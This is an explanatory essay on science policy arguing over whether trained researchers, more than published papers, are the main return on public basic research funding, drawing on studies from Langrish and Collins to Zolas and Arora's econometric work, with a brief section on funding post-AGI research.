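# Trained people as the main product of basic research funding

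## What does it mean to call trained people the main product of research?

People do basic research to understand something, without a specific application in view. In rich countries, governments pay for the largest share of it, and universities do much of the work. The usual argument for this public spending is that scientists publish discoveries that companies, hospitals and public agencies later use. Since the 1970s, some science-policy scholars have argued that a large part of the benefit also comes through people who train on research projects and then take jobs elsewhere. Some writers go further and call trained people the main product of research.

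The line between basic and applied research is blurry. Hughes and Martin (2012), in *Enhancing Impact*, a review of publicly funded research in Britain, call the old split misleading. They cite a survey of academics in which 35 per cent of the work funded by the UK's Research Councils was basic research with a use in mind and 21 per cent was "pure" basic research. In practice, many studies of basic research look at university research as a whole.

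### The linear model and its critics

The account built on discoveries is usually called the linear model of innovation. In *The Linear model of innovation*, Godin (2006) describes it as a sequence that starts with basic research, continues with applied research and development, and ends with production and diffusion. Godin says nobody had documented where the model came from. Something close to it did appear in official papers. Luke Georghiou, a professor of science policy at Manchester, quotes Britain's Council for Scientific Policy, which wrote in 1967 that basic research provides "most of the original discoveries from which all other progress flows".

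Around 1960 the economists Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow developed a theory of why governments should fund basic research. Keith Pavitt, a science-policy professor at the University of Sussex, summarizes it in *National policies for technical change* (1996). The theory treats the information researchers write down as the only useful output of basic research. This information costs a lot to produce and almost nothing to copy, and economists call it a public good. Society benefits most if everyone can use it freely, but a company that paid for it could not keep the gains to itself. Companies therefore fund too little research, and the government has to make up the difference.

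By the 1980s the argument had begun to weaken. Pavitt (2002), in *Knowledge about knowledge since Nelson & Winter*, lists facts that do not fit it. Many small countries in north-western Europe did relatively more basic research than the United States, although the argument implies that they should have relied on American research because it was free to use. Companies in science-based industries publish extensively, although the argument implies that they should keep their results secret or patent them. Pavitt had already reported in *National policies for technical change* that large European and Japanese chemical and electronics firms each published more than 200 papers a year, and sometimes as many as 500.

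Patents also cited papers less often than the theory would predict. According to the same 1996 article, refereed journals made up 7.2 per cent of the sources cited in US patents granted in 1994, while academic research accounted for about 17 per cent of all research and development. Since universities produced only about 70 per cent of the journal papers, Pavitt estimated that academic research supplied less than a third of the information one would expect from its share of the spending. Patent citations are a rough measure, because an inventor can use a paper without citing it. The average also combines industries that use published science heavily, such as drugs, with others that hardly use it, such as aircraft and cars.

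*The benefits from publicly funded research* (Martin and Tang, 2007) criticizes the linear model more systematically. It argues that demand for new products shapes innovation at least as much as science does, and that new technology feeds back into research through better equipment. Engineers rely on trial and error as well as on theory. Research in one country produces gains in others, sometimes decades later. All this makes it very hard to say how much of an economic gain came from any particular piece of research, which is known as the attribution problem. The last objection, and the most relevant one here, is that the model assumes the output of research is codified.

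Codified knowledge is knowledge written down so that others can use it. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people have not written down or cannot fully write down, and it moves mainly with the people who have it. For example, a published laboratory method lists quantities and temperatures, but someone who has run it many times also knows what a spoiled sample looks like and which steps need less care.

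Pavitt argued that his puzzles disappear if useful knowledge is mostly tacit. Countries pay for their own research because expertise does not cross borders easily. Companies publish to show academics which problems they care about, which gives them access to what those academics know. They also need trained staff to use results from elsewhere, an ability economists call absorptive capacity. But Pavitt cautioned that policymakers may now be so taken with tacit knowledge that they put too much faith in regional clusters such as Silicon Valley, since Stanford serves far more than its own region.

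### The seven channels

A channel is a way that research benefits the economy or society. Martin and Tang's version of the list has seven channels. They worked at the Science Policy Research Unit (SPRU) at Sussex, which had reviewed the evidence on these channels several times since the mid-1990s. Three of the examples here come from their own case studies, and the rest come from their review of earlier work.

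1. *An increase in the stock of useful knowledge.* Scientists used Autosub, an unmanned submarine from Southampton, to map manganese in Scottish sea lochs. Too much manganese can make a water supply fail European drinking standards.
2. *A supply of skilled graduates and researchers.* A new recruit arrives at a company knowing recent science and able to run advanced instruments.
3. *New instruments and methods.* The scanning electron microscope is one of several research tools that industry took up.
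4. *Networks.* A company scientist on good terms with one academic can reach that person's colleagues around the world for advice.
5. *Greater capacity to solve problems.* Researchers in Manchester found a way to remove the effects of fog and rain from live camera pictures, and the UK Highways Agency bought the equipment to monitor traffic.
6. *New firms.* IDMoS, a company spun out of the University of Dundee, developed a device for detecting tooth decay while it is still reversible.
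7. *Social knowledge.* Social scientists laid the basis for national statistics, censuses and the economic models that governments use.

Other authors count the benefits of research differently. In *The Relationship Between Science and Technology* (1994), Harvey Brooks, a Harvard science-policy scholar, named at least six ways in which science contributes to technology. One of them was research practice as a source of new human skills. Hughes and Martin list eight "pathways". Martin and Tang suspected their own list was incomplete, since an outstanding research group may also attract multinational companies to a region.

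The overlap between the channels matters more than the length of the list. Graduates bring problem-solving ability and skill with instruments when they join a company, so the third and fifth channels work partly through recruitment. Founders of new firms take tacit knowledge out of the university. Martin and Tang even include tacit knowledge, along with codified knowledge, in the stock of useful knowledge. An analyst who credits people with all the knowledge and skills they carry will therefore find them at work in most of the seven channels, while one who counts only hiring will find them in one. Whether people are the "main" product depends partly on which of these methods the analyst uses.

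The cost of training is also hard to isolate, because papers and trained people are joint products of the same activity. A doctoral student's project produces a thesis, perhaps some articles, and a person who can do research, all from one stipend and one laboratory bench, so any division of the cost among them is a matter of convention. Pavitt argued in a 1990s article for Times Higher Education that the most productive academic investments are in world-class research closely linked to postgraduate teaching, because that combination is likely to give the best training in problem-solving. If so, a funder cannot simply pay for the training without the research.

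### How the idea developed

Trained people appeared among the benefits of research well before anyone ranked them first. In 1972 John Langrish, Michael Gibbons and two colleagues published *Wealth from Knowledge*, a study of 84 winners of the Queen's Award, a British prize for industry. According to Georghiou, they found that basic research gave industry techniques for investigating problems, people trained in those techniques and in scientific thinking, and an occasional breakthrough that led to a series of other innovations.

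Gibbons and Ron Johnston followed with *The roles of science in technological innovation* (1974), which Martin and Tang cite as the earliest of the studies suggesting that recruitment is the most important way firms benefit from basic research. In a companion article, *Characteristics of information usage in technological innovation* (1975), Johnston and Gibbons traced the information that helped to solve technical problems in thirty innovations then under way in British industry. Information from the literature contributed as much as information from personal contact, and the work went best when people used the two together. Better-educated problem-solvers were also better at choosing where to look for information. These findings make it harder to rank people above papers, because part of what training gives people seems to be the ability to use papers.

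Pavitt used the finding to argue about policy. In *What makes basic research economically useful?* (1991), he complained that analysts gave too much attention to the few scientific fields whose results have direct technological uses, and too little to the much wider range of fields whose skills feed into most technologies. In a 1996 article, he called training in research skills the most important justification for public subsidy, because companies that train researchers may lose them to other employers and so will train too few. This argument is about who will pay for training, so it could hold even if research papers were worth more than trained researchers.

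The reviews from SPRU brought the idea to a wider audience. *The economic benefits of publicly funded basic research* (Salter and Martin, 2001) sorted the benefits into six categories. According to a note in Sussex's own repository, the article had a dramatic effect on how policymakers saw the matter, and its message was "talent not technology". The article's abstract is more cautious, stating that the importance of each kind of benefit varies by scientific field, technology and industry, so no simple model is possible.

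Much of this literature came from one research unit, so outside checks are useful. *The impact of publicly funded basic research* (McMillan and Hamilton, 2003) came from two American universities and used mainly biomedical evidence. According to Martin and Tang, McMillan and Hamilton judged the movement of trained scientists from universities into industry vital to technology transfer. They also found that publications from publicly funded research formed a substantial part of the science the biomedical industry drew on. Their review therefore supports the importance of trained people without treating publications as less important.

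The argument has become associated with a remark by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, quoted in Time's 1948 profile *The Eternal Apprentice*, that the best way to send information is "to wrap it up in a person". Oppenheimer, then director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, was explaining why he wanted scholars such as Niels Bohr and Paul Dirac to keep coming back for visits. He was talking about established thinkers exchanging ideas, not about training students or what governments should fund. Stephan (2007) linked the phrase to newly trained researchers by using it in the title of *Wrapping It Up in a Person*, a study of new PhDs who took jobs in industry.

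### Three claims of different strength

The modest version of the idea is that trained people are one of several benefits of research. Hardly anyone seems to dispute this. CaSE's *Impacts of Investment in the Science & Engineering Research Base* (2009), a report from a British group that campaigns for science funding, calls skilled scientists and engineers "one of the most predictable and rapid outputs" of research. Hughes and Martin describe the movement of people as one of the most important pathways.

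A bolder claim is that trained people are the most valuable thing companies get from basic research. Martin and Tang report that many studies, dating from 1974 to 2003, found this. Pavitt said much the same in Times Higher Education, putting trained researchers at the top of the list of what business practitioners value.

The boldest claim is that trained people account for the largest part of the total social return, meaning everything that anyone gains from the research, whether they are patients, taxpayers, people in other countries or the trained people themselves. Statements close to this appear mostly in opinion pieces. James Fawcett, a Cambridge lecturer writing in the 1990s, thought that the most economically valuable product of science in the long term was probably the education of those who take part in it. He reasoned from British industry's shortage of scientifically literate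 staff and offered no measurement. His claim is also narrower than the boldest one, because economic value leaves out a good deal of what people want from science. University Affairs' *Researchers for tomorrow*, a Canadian article, calls researchers in training "by far the most important 'vehicles'" for bringing university research to society.

Martin and Tang go no further than the claim about firms. They hold that a formal, rigorous comparison of the channels is not possible, because the benefits of some are too hard to quantify, at least within a reasonable time. The two positions are consistent, since a research manager can say that new recruits matter more to the company than journal articles do without quantifying the benefits of either. But such answers are limited evidence. Martin and Tang warn that the surveys focus on large firms and depend on managers who may have incomplete knowledge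 or biased views.

A survey of managers can't show how much society as a whole gains from research. When a published finding changes what doctors prescribe, patients gain even if no company hires anyone. Such a survey can also undercount the value of training, because a scientist who goes to work for a regulator or a school may do a lot of good that no company notices. Studies that try to measure the shares of the return directly also have to deal with joint products, so the boldest claim is not settled either way.

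### Research on problems after AGI

The same reasoning has recently been applied to post-AGI research, a field far from chemistry and engineering. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Post-AGI research is work done now on problems that researchers expect to arise once AGI exists. One such problem is whether digital minds would have moral status, and what people would owe them if they did. Another is how to divide the resources of space among countries, companies or individuals. A third is how people would earn a living, or share income, if machines did most paid work.

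Much post-AGI research is speculative, and its written answers may prove wrong or premature. Some people argue that it still deserves support, chiefly because it trains experts who will be ready when the problems arrive. People make a similar argument for basic research, but the studies supporting that argument mostly tracked scientists and engineers who joined companies that already had work for them. The question is whether, and under what conditions, such evidence supports funding post-AGI research mainly for the people it trains.

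## What do trained researchers carry with them, and where do they take it?

The argument for trained people as a product of research holds only if researchers know something useful that others cannot learn from their papers, and take jobs in which they can use it. Sociologists and management scholars have studied what researchers know, often through interviews and surveys. Economists have used payroll and census records to find out where researchers go to work.

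### Building a laser from written sources

In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied how British physicists learned to build a new kind of gas laser. He found the subject by chance in 1970, while wandering around the University of Essex's laboratories looking for ideas for his master's thesis, which he wrote about a group that was trying to copy the laser (Physics Today, *Q&A*, 2021).

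TEA stands for "transversely excited atmospheric". Physicists wanted to raise the gas pressure inside lasers to get more power, but at higher pressures an electric current tends to arc through the gas instead of spreading evenly. A Canadian defence laboratory solved this in 1968 by sending pulses of current across the laser's axis that were too short for an arc to form. The work stayed secret until early 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

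In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were building it, and he interviewed members of each. He later visited the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain. The laser made a good test case because success was easy to recognize.

Several of the people Collins spoke to had tried to build the laser from written sources alone, but none had succeeded, even with unpublished drafts and internal reports. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or staff transfers. Collins counted twelve links through which the technique passed between laboratories. Four of them involved someone spending a longer period at the source laboratory, for example on a fellowship or student placement.

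One reason was that the builders themselves did not know which details mattered. Only previous experience allowed a physicist at the Canadian laboratory to work out that another group's laser depended on the inductance of its transformer, which people then thought insignificant. Conversely, the source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One laboratory found them impossible to make, but another British laboratory filed them roughly to shape, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins thought that cooperation could have saved about six months and £2,000. He also heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the particulars but had never built the laser.

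Some failures happened for the simpler reason that physicists held information back. Collins found that the early articles served mainly to claim priority. Laboratories that saw each other as competitors often answered a visitor's questions without volunteering anything more, and one scientist admitted to telling "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". A more detailed article might therefore have worked better. By the time Collins published, one had appeared with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, and an American university group was trying to build a laser from it. The group first telephoned its authors to check the measurements, and after the call decided to use a different electrode material. Collins did not yet know whether the attempt would succeed.

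He also warned that his case was probably unusually favourable. The field was new, so the physicists had not picked up much of the relevant know-how as students, and in experimental work a good deal of know-how goes into objects that an observer can see. He thought the argument also applied to theoretical science, but his reasons were philosophical and did not come from the laser study.

The study is stronger evidence for the importance of personal contact than of hiring. In eight of the twelve links, physicists learned what they needed without anyone moving to another workplace for long. Personal contact can also become less necessary once a technique is sold as a product. Two Canadian firms were already manufacturing the laser, and one British laboratory bought a laser after failing to build its own.

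### Absorptive capacity

The physicists could learn from a visit because they already knew a good deal about lasers, and those with more relevant expertise tended to need fewer visits. Cohen and Levinthal (1990) similarly argued in *Absorptive Capacity* that a company's ability to recognize the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially depends largely on what the company already knows about related subjects. They called this ability absorptive capacity.

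Cohen and Levinthal started from the psychology of learning. People store new information by linking it to things they already know, so they learn best when a subject is close to one they have mastered. In one experiment that Cohen and Levinthal cite, students who knew the programming language Pascal learned a second language, LISP, much more effectively than students who had never programmed. Someone who has only brief exposure to a type of problem, and gives up before mastering it, will carry little over to the next. This would help to explain why several years of research training might achieve something that a short course cannot. But Cohen and Levinthal were writing about learning in general and did not compare doctorates with other kinds of training.

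A company may rely on a "gatekeeper", an employee who follows outside research and explains it to colleagues, but the colleagues must know enough to understand the explanation. Staff need some shared knowledge so that they can talk to one another. They also need different backgrounds, so that somebody is likely to recognize an idea that is new to the others.

Cohen and Levinthal argued that a company cannot simply hire people who already have the knowledge it needs to develop products, because much of that knowledge concerns the company's own routines, problems and outside contacts, and people learn it only by working there. They cited research that found new technical staff took considerable time to become fully integrated. A new PhD is therefore likely to be worth most to an employer that already has competent scientists.

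A company that stops investing in a fast-moving field may no longer notice which developments matter and so see no reason to start again, even as catching up becomes more expensive. Cohen and Levinthal called this "lockout". The risk of lockout gives companies a reason to do some basic research even when competitors can read the results, because the research keeps their staff able to follow the field and respond quickly to others' advances.

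Cohen and Levinthal tested their theory with data on American companies' spending on research and development (R&D). Economists usually expect companies to spend less on R&D when valuable knowledge leaks easily to competitors. Cohen and Levinthal predicted that leaks would also encourage spending, because a company has to do its own research before it can use what leaks from others. In chemicals and electrical equipment, companies did spend more relative to their sales where more knowledge leaked, although the result fell just short of statistical significance under one of the methods. Cohen and Levinthal said this was not a direct test of their model. Because it measured R&D spending, it also cannot show how much of a company's absorptive capacity comes from university-trained people.

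Martin and Tang describe later evidence that supports this. Caro and colleagues found in 2003 that university patents led to more interaction only with firms that had a certain level of absorptive capacity. Another team compared countries within the same industry and found that those furthest behind the leaders caught up particularly fast if they invested heavily in R&D.

### General methods and specialist knowledge

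Studies of scientists who left academic research suggest that much of what they learned there is general enough to be useful beyond a narrow range of jobs, even if people learn best when new material is close to what they already know.

Zellner (2002), in *Evaluating the social economic benefits of publicly funded basic research*, separated the propositional knowledge that science produces, such as theories and findings, from the general problem-solving procedures that scientists use to produce it. Telling whether a strange reading comes from the sample or the instrument is one such procedure. Zellner argued that studies of basic research pay too much attention to propositional knowledge. The procedures are useful to almost any company that does R&D, but they can spread only so far without the people who have mastered them. He concluded that assessing the social value of basic research requires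 following the careers of scientists who move into business.

*The economic effects of basic research* (2003) reports a survey of scientists who had left German basic research for industry. According to Martin and Tang, the survey showed that these scientists mainly transferred knowledge that underlies complex problem-solving in basic research, and that applying the latest theoretical insights mattered less. A plausible reason is that a company with competent staff can read about a new theory without hiring its author, but scientists rarely write down in full how they attack hard problems. That skill is also useful for many products, while a scientist's specialty will seldom match a company's products exactly.

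In surveys of this kind, people may find it hard to tell which of their abilities came from research training. Zellner's survey also covered only scientists who had left academic research. Scientists with the most valuable theoretical knowledge may have had the best reasons to stay, in which case the survey would understate how useful theory is. Dreier, Göthner and Lawson (2025) surveyed 469 scientists in Germany and followed up more than three years later. The intention to leave academia was by far the best predictor of a move to industry. Scientists who had a job offer but did not want to leave were the least likely to go.

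Evidence from Britain supports Zellner's main finding and extends it to other kinds of work. Lee, Miozzo and Laredo (2010), in *Career patterns and competences of PhDs in science and engineering*, surveyed people with doctorates from one research-based university and found that they most often worked outside the conventional technical occupations. Another version of the paper, *Careers and competences of PhDs in science and engineering* (Larédo, Lee and Miozzo, 2010), gives more detail about which parts of their training they valued. Those in technical jobs in manufacturing valued transferable skills and general knowledge of their subject more than specialist knowledge of their thesis topic. For those outside technical occupations, transferable skills mattered more than subject knowledge. People in all three career types surveyed valued general analytical and problem-solving skills.

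These skills do not transfer fully between employers, however. Lee (2011), a doctoral thesis, found that even general and sector-specific knowledge is partly tied to the organisation where people use it. This fits Cohen and Levinthal's view that a recruit has to combine outside expertise with knowledge of the firm. A researcher who arrives with excellent problem-solving methods may still need a year or two to learn what the employer needs solved.

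### Training in fields with few applications

If general methods matter most, research should produce useful people even in fields whose discoveries have little commercial use. Radio astronomers, for instance, study stars and galaxies through the radio waves they emit, and few companies have any direct use for the results. Martin and Irvine (1981), in *Spin-Off from Basic Science*, examined British radio astronomy for two kinds of economic benefit: technology that finds uses elsewhere and the training of skilled people. Martin and Tang list it with the studies that rank recruitment first among the benefits to firms. Ben Martin co-wrote both works, so the later citation is not an independent check.

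American astronomers were moving into industry at about the same time. In *Astronomers working in industry*, Bless and King (1981) described how the academic job market had worsened in the 1970s and reported the views of four former academics who recommended the aerospace industry. Bless and King noted that people often saw astronomers as impractically trained. A general skill is of little use in the job market if employers do not believe that an applicant has it. The views of four people who made the move cannot show how the average astronomer fared. Since scarce academic jobs pushed astronomers towards industry, their move does not prove that companies had been looking for them.

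Connor, Court and Morris (1994), in *The Training Benefits of Big Science*, compared PhD students in particle physics, space science and astronomy with students in "small science". They surveyed students at several British universities and carried out case studies with employers. In the case studies, they found few differences in the range or quality of the recruits' work-related skills. The two groups of students were also similar in academic ability, personal characteristics and reasons for taking a PhD.

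This suggests that students lose little as future employees by working on a remote subject. It also means training alone gives a funder little reason to choose an expensive field over a cheap one. But the comparison cannot show that the training made either group good at their jobs, because employers might have been equally pleased with both groups if both were made up of able people.

### Tracking doctoral recipients through payroll records

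Much of this evidence comes from small groups. Britain tried to document the benefits of research on a much larger scale by commissioning almost 7,000 case studies, at a direct cost of more than £34 million, but the case studies had no common standard of evidence. Zolas, Stephan and colleagues (2015) used administrative records instead, in a paper with the same title as Stephan's *Wrapping It Up in a Person*.

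The team used payroll data from eight large public universities (Indiana, Iowa, Michigan, Minnesota, Ohio State, Penn State, Purdue and Wisconsin) that recorded how much time each person charged to funded research projects. They matched graduate students to their dissertations and then to US Census Bureau records of employers and earnings. This gave them 3,197 people who had worked on research grants, received a doctorate between 2009 and 2011 and then taken a job at a different institution. The table compares where these people worked in the year after they left with where the US workforce as a whole worked.

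| Destination | Doctoral recipients (%) | US workforce (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Academia | 57.1 | 10.7 |
| Companies that perform R&D | 17.0 | 10.8 |
| Companies that do not perform R&D | 21.7 | 75.0 |
| Government | 4.1 | 3.5 |

Of the full sample, 38.7 per cent went into industry. About 44 per cent of that group joined companies that perform R&D, compared with about 13 per cent of all Americans working in industry. The recruits to these R&D companies most resemble those in Cohen and Levinthal's theory, but they made up only about one in six of the full sample. Many of the 57.1 per cent who went to academia probably took temporary postdoctoral posts, so the share who eventually reached industry may be much higher.

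The graduates clustered in technical industries. The shares working in pharmaceuticals, semiconductors and computer systems design were 4 to 19 times the US average. Engineers were the most likely to enter industry, followed by mathematicians and computer scientists. Engineers, physicists and computer scientists were the most likely to join companies less than five years old, which economists think contribute a lot to economic growth.

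The graduates also tended to join large, high-paying employers. Zolas and colleagues found that median annual payroll per employee was over $90,000 at the workplaces that hired these graduates, compared with just under $61,000 at workplaces of companies that perform R&D and just over $33,000 at American workplaces overall. The median workplace that hired them had 1,084 employees, compared with 73 nationally.

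These pay figures cover everyone at the workplace, including managers and support staff, and the graduates often earned less. In the first year after the doctorate, average earnings were above $65,000 in engineering and in mathematics and computer science, but $36,000 in biology, where many people take postdoctoral posts. Among those who went into industry, engineers earned almost $80,000 on average, and mathematicians and computer scientists almost $90,000.

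Only about 22 per cent of the graduates stayed in the state where they had studied, and about 13 per cent stayed within 50 miles of their university. Those who joined companies that perform R&D were less likely to stay in the state (16.6 per cent) than those who joined other companies (36.0 per cent). California, which has 12 per cent of the US population, attracted 19 per cent of the graduates who left their university's state. A state that pays for research mainly to supply its own companies with scientists can therefore expect most of those scientists to leave.

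Many of the eight universities have large engineering programmes and medical schools, so the results may not hold for other kinds of institution. The researchers could not follow people who left the United States, and they tracked the others for only a year or two. They hoped the linked records would later allow studies of longer careers and of the businesses that trained researchers start.

A more basic limitation is that payroll records show where people work and how much they earn, but not what they know or whether they use it. Zolas and colleagues argue that companies get much of their knowledge from research institutions by hiring people, and they cite earlier sociological work in support. Their own figures are consistent with this, but they would also be consistent with large companies hiring PhDs because they were clever and hard-working, not for what they had learned. Surveys such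 as Zellner's, despite their weaknesses, give better evidence about the use of knowledge.

### Separating training from selection

Zolas and colleagues call their analysis descriptive and make no claim about causes. The main obstacle is selection. Universities choose doctoral students partly for their ability and determination, and many of these students would have found good jobs without a doctorate. The difference in earnings between people with doctorates and other people is therefore the sum of two parts:

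- the effect of training, which is what people with doctorates earn minus what they would have earned without one;
- the effect of selection, which is what people with doctorates would have earned without one minus what the other people earn.

Suppose people with doctorates earn $80,000 on average and other graduates earn $55,000. If the people with doctorates would have earned $70,000 without the degree, training accounts for $10,000 of the gap and selection for $15,000. Career records can show the two averages but not the $70,000, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without a doctorate.

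The problem is especially serious when the comparison group is broad. Zolas and colleagues compared their sample with the whole US workforce, including people who never went to university, though they call this a benchmark and not a formal control group. The same doubt applies to economists' estimates of salary gains for trainees at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. A funder also needs to know what the grant changed. If a student would have trained anyway on a fellowship or at another university, the grant did not add a trained person, even if the training was excellent.

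Better answers require comparing people who were similar before some of them trained. Zolas and colleagues call for using suitable comparison groups, or events that change who receives training for reasons unrelated to ability. Economists have looked for similar events in the history of science, such as governments dismissing scientists or forcing them to emigrate.

Even a reliable estimate of the effect on earnings would measure something narrower than the benefit to society. Zolas and colleagues call earnings an imperfect measure of the value of skills, especially for people who are still training. The biologists in their sample earned little more than half as much as the engineers in the first year, but a postdoctoral researcher who helps explain a disease may benefit many patients who never contribute to that researcher's salary. Earnings can also exaggerate the benefit. If employers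 treat a doctorate mainly as a sign of ability the applicant already had, the graduate gets a better job at the expense of another applicant, and the economy produces no more than before.

For a government, the benefit of research training to other people matters more than the graduate's own salary. If most of the gain went to graduates, they would have good reason to pay for the training themselves, perhaps with a loan, and the case for public funding would be weaker.

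## How much of the return comes through people, and how much through papers?

Career records show where trained researchers go to work, but not whether they are worth more to society than the papers from the same research. To compare the two, economists need a setting where they can measure both. One team has estimated how American companies responded when universities supplied more papers, more PhD graduates or more patents. Another has added up the benefits of a particle collider in euros. In both studies trained people contributed much more than papers, but the choice of method explains part of the gap.

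### Matching university science to companies

*The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2023) examines how companies' own research and inventing changed when universities and other public institutions produced more papers, more people with doctorates or more patented inventions. It covers 3,372 publicly traded American companies between 1986 and 2015, all of which had reported R&D spending and held at least one patent.

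No company draws on all of university science; a drug company, for example, has little use for a thesis on bridge design. Arora and colleagues therefore estimated how much of each output was relevant to each company, whether or not the company used it.

- *Papers.* They sorted papers into 25 broad subfields and weighted each subfield by its share of the company's own recent papers. Suppose a company had published 80 per cent of its papers in chemistry and 20 per cent in biology, while outside researchers published 50,000 papers in chemistry and 30,000 in biology. Its relevant supply would be 0.8 × 50,000 + 0.2 × 30,000, or 46,000 papers. Older papers also counted, but lost 15 per cent of their weight each year.
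- *Trained people.* They collected 771,023 science and engineering dissertations from American universities. A language-processing program called SPECTER compared the abstract of each dissertation with the abstracts of the company's patents. A dissertation counted if it was among the 1,000 closest matches to any of those patents, and closer matches counted for more.
- *University patents.* They weighted patents granted to American universities by technical class, according to the mix of classes in the company's own recent patents.

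One of their examples is Arifur Rahman, who finished a doctorate at MIT in December 2000 on the connections inside computer chips. SPECTER ranked his dissertation among the closest matches to five patents that the chip maker Lattice received that year, and Lattice hired him in 2001. The average company had about 6,400 relevant dissertations in a five-year period, so most of the people who wrote them never work there. The measure captures the supply of suitable people, and Arora and colleagues assume that a larger supply makes research and invention cheaper for a company.

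### Using congressional politics to isolate cause

A simple comparison of these numbers would mislead. If chemists discovered a promising new kind of battery, universities would train more battery chemists and companies would file more battery patents, even if no company hired any of the graduates. Arora and colleagues therefore needed changes in university science that were unrelated to technical opportunity, and they looked for changes that came from Congress.

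1. *Predict each agency's budget from politics.* Subcommittees of the House and Senate draft the budgets of the federal agencies that pay for research. The economists predicted each agency's R&D budget from the majority party's share of the seats on its subcommittees and the Democrats' share. Budgets tended to be larger when the majority was narrow, perhaps because it had to pay for more of the minority's priorities, and when Democrats held more seats.
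2. *Follow the money to the science.* For papers, they calculated how much each subfield relied on each agency. For dissertations, they looked at which agencies had funded the student's adviser. For university patents, they looked at which agencies had funded the papers that those patents cited.
3. *Work out each company's exposure.* They combined these figures with measures of relevance like those above. If politics raised the budget for medical research, a drug company would see a larger increase in relevant graduates than a chip maker would.
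4. *Estimate the response.* They kept only the part of the change in university science that the predicted budgets could explain, and measured how companies' patents, papers and hiring changed with it. They also removed fixed differences between companies and anything that affected all companies in the same year.

Economists call a source of variation like this an instrumental variable. For it to work, the make-up of a subcommittee must affect companies only through university science. The most obvious exception is that agencies also give grants and contracts to companies directly, so Arora and colleagues controlled for that money. The method also requires that federal funding produce more graduates. Shvadron (2024), in *Essays on Corporate Science and Firms' Interactions with Academia*, found that American universities produced about 80 additional domestic PhD graduates for every 100 dissertations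 the government funded.

In the simple comparison, companies patented slightly more when universities patented more, but after the economists corrected it by using only the variation that came from politics, companies patented less.

### How companies responded

The table shows the estimated response when each university output rises by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely companies differ from one another) and the other two stay the same. "Leading scientists" are employees listed in the directory *American Men & Women of Science*.

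| Increase in | Company patents | Company papers | Leading scientists employed | R&D spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant dissertations | +53% | +22% | +9% | +33% |
| Relevant university patents | −51% | −33% | −8% | −38% (weaker evidence) |
| Relevant papers | No clear effect | No clear effect | Very small rise | No clear effect |

A standard deviation is an enormous change here. For dissertations it was 9,709, when the average company had only 6,413, so the supply would have to more than double. Arora and colleagues also calculated the percentages by taking the slope at the average and extending it in a straight line, although the equation they estimated is a curve. Without its control variables, the equation for patents is:

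ln(1 + company patents) = 0.338 × ln(1 + dissertations) − 0.256 × ln(1 + university patents) + 0.021 × ln(1 + papers)

According to this equation, a 10 per cent rise in relevant dissertations gives about 3 per cent more company patents, and a 10 per cent rise in relevant university patents gives about 2 per cent fewer. The figure for papers is too small to distinguish from zero. For an average company, following the curve, a one-standard-deviation rise in dissertations gives about 38 per cent more company patents, and a one-standard-deviation rise in university patents gives about 25 per cent fewer. The headline figures of 53 and 51 per cent have the right direction but exaggerate the size of these effects.

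There are two possible reasons why university inventions make companies invent less. A company might license an invention and stop working on its own version, in which case it would patent less but be worth more. Or a start-up might use the invention to compete with the company, which would then be worth less. Arora and colleagues found that companies' market value fell relative to their assets when relevant university patents increased, so they concluded that competition was the stronger effect. University patents grew much faster than the number of relevant graduates over the period. Arora and colleagues estimated that the two trends together reduced the average company's patenting by about 1.5 per cent a year.

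Companies at the technological frontier gained more from trained people than other companies did, and university patents hardly reduced their patenting. Arora and colleagues counted a company as being at the frontier if its output of novel patents was in the top tenth that year. Both findings agree with Cohen and Levinthal's argument about absorptive capacity. Arora and colleagues found a benefit from trained people in every industry they examined, making it their most consistent result across industries.

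### A result that changed between versions

The finding on papers has been less stable than the finding on people. Lia Sheer, one of the five economists, presented an earlier version at the Max Planck Institute's *Innovation & Entrepreneurship Seminar* (2023). According to that version's abstract, public knowledge crowded out companies' own research, except at the technological frontier. By November 2023, the estimated effect of papers was indistinguishable from zero, and the economists questioned in their working paper whether companies benefit from freely available science.

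*Management Science* has since accepted a revised version, as Freeman News' *Research Notes* (2026) announced. *The Effect of University Science on Corporate Innovation* still concludes that PhD graduates raise company innovation and that university patents substitute for company patents. It is more cautious about papers, reporting little "direct contemporaneous response on average" and finding that papers and company research reinforce each other more in the life sciences and near the technological frontier. All the percentages above come from the 2023 working paper.

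Some of this variation was already visible in 2023, when Arora and colleagues measured trained people in two other ways, by scientific field and by whether patents had cited the published dissertation. With these measures, papers had a statistically significant effect on company patents. A 10 per cent increase in relevant papers went with about a 0.5 per cent increase in patents. The effect of trained people was still six or seven times as large, but "little effect" describes the results for papers better than "no effect".

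The evidence on the life sciences was also mixed. The working paper's text describes public knowledge as somewhat encouraging companies in that sector to innovate. In the estimates by industry, life-science companies published more in response to outside papers than other companies did, but their patenting responded less.

### What the comparison of companies may miss

Dissertations were matched to companies more precisely than papers were. SPECTER matched dissertations to patents by topic, so it could pick out the thesis on chip connections for the chip maker. The main measure of public knowledge instead used 25 subfields as broad as mathematics or chemical sciences. The papers counted as relevant to a company therefore included many unrelated to its work, which makes a real effect harder to find. The measure also counted no papers as relevant to companies that had published nothing recently,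 even if their engineers read journals every day. Arora and colleagues repeated the analysis with only companies that published and again found no clear effect, so this second problem probably did not produce the result, but the broad subfields could still have done so.

The dissertation measure may also capture benefits that didn't come from trained people. A surge of theses on a topic usually comes with a surge of related papers, software and conference talks, often from the same laboratories. If companies learned from those, some of the benefit would appear in the figures as a benefit from trained people. The economists checked carefully that they had separated the effect of people from that of inventions, but it is harder to separate it from the effect of closely related written knowledge.

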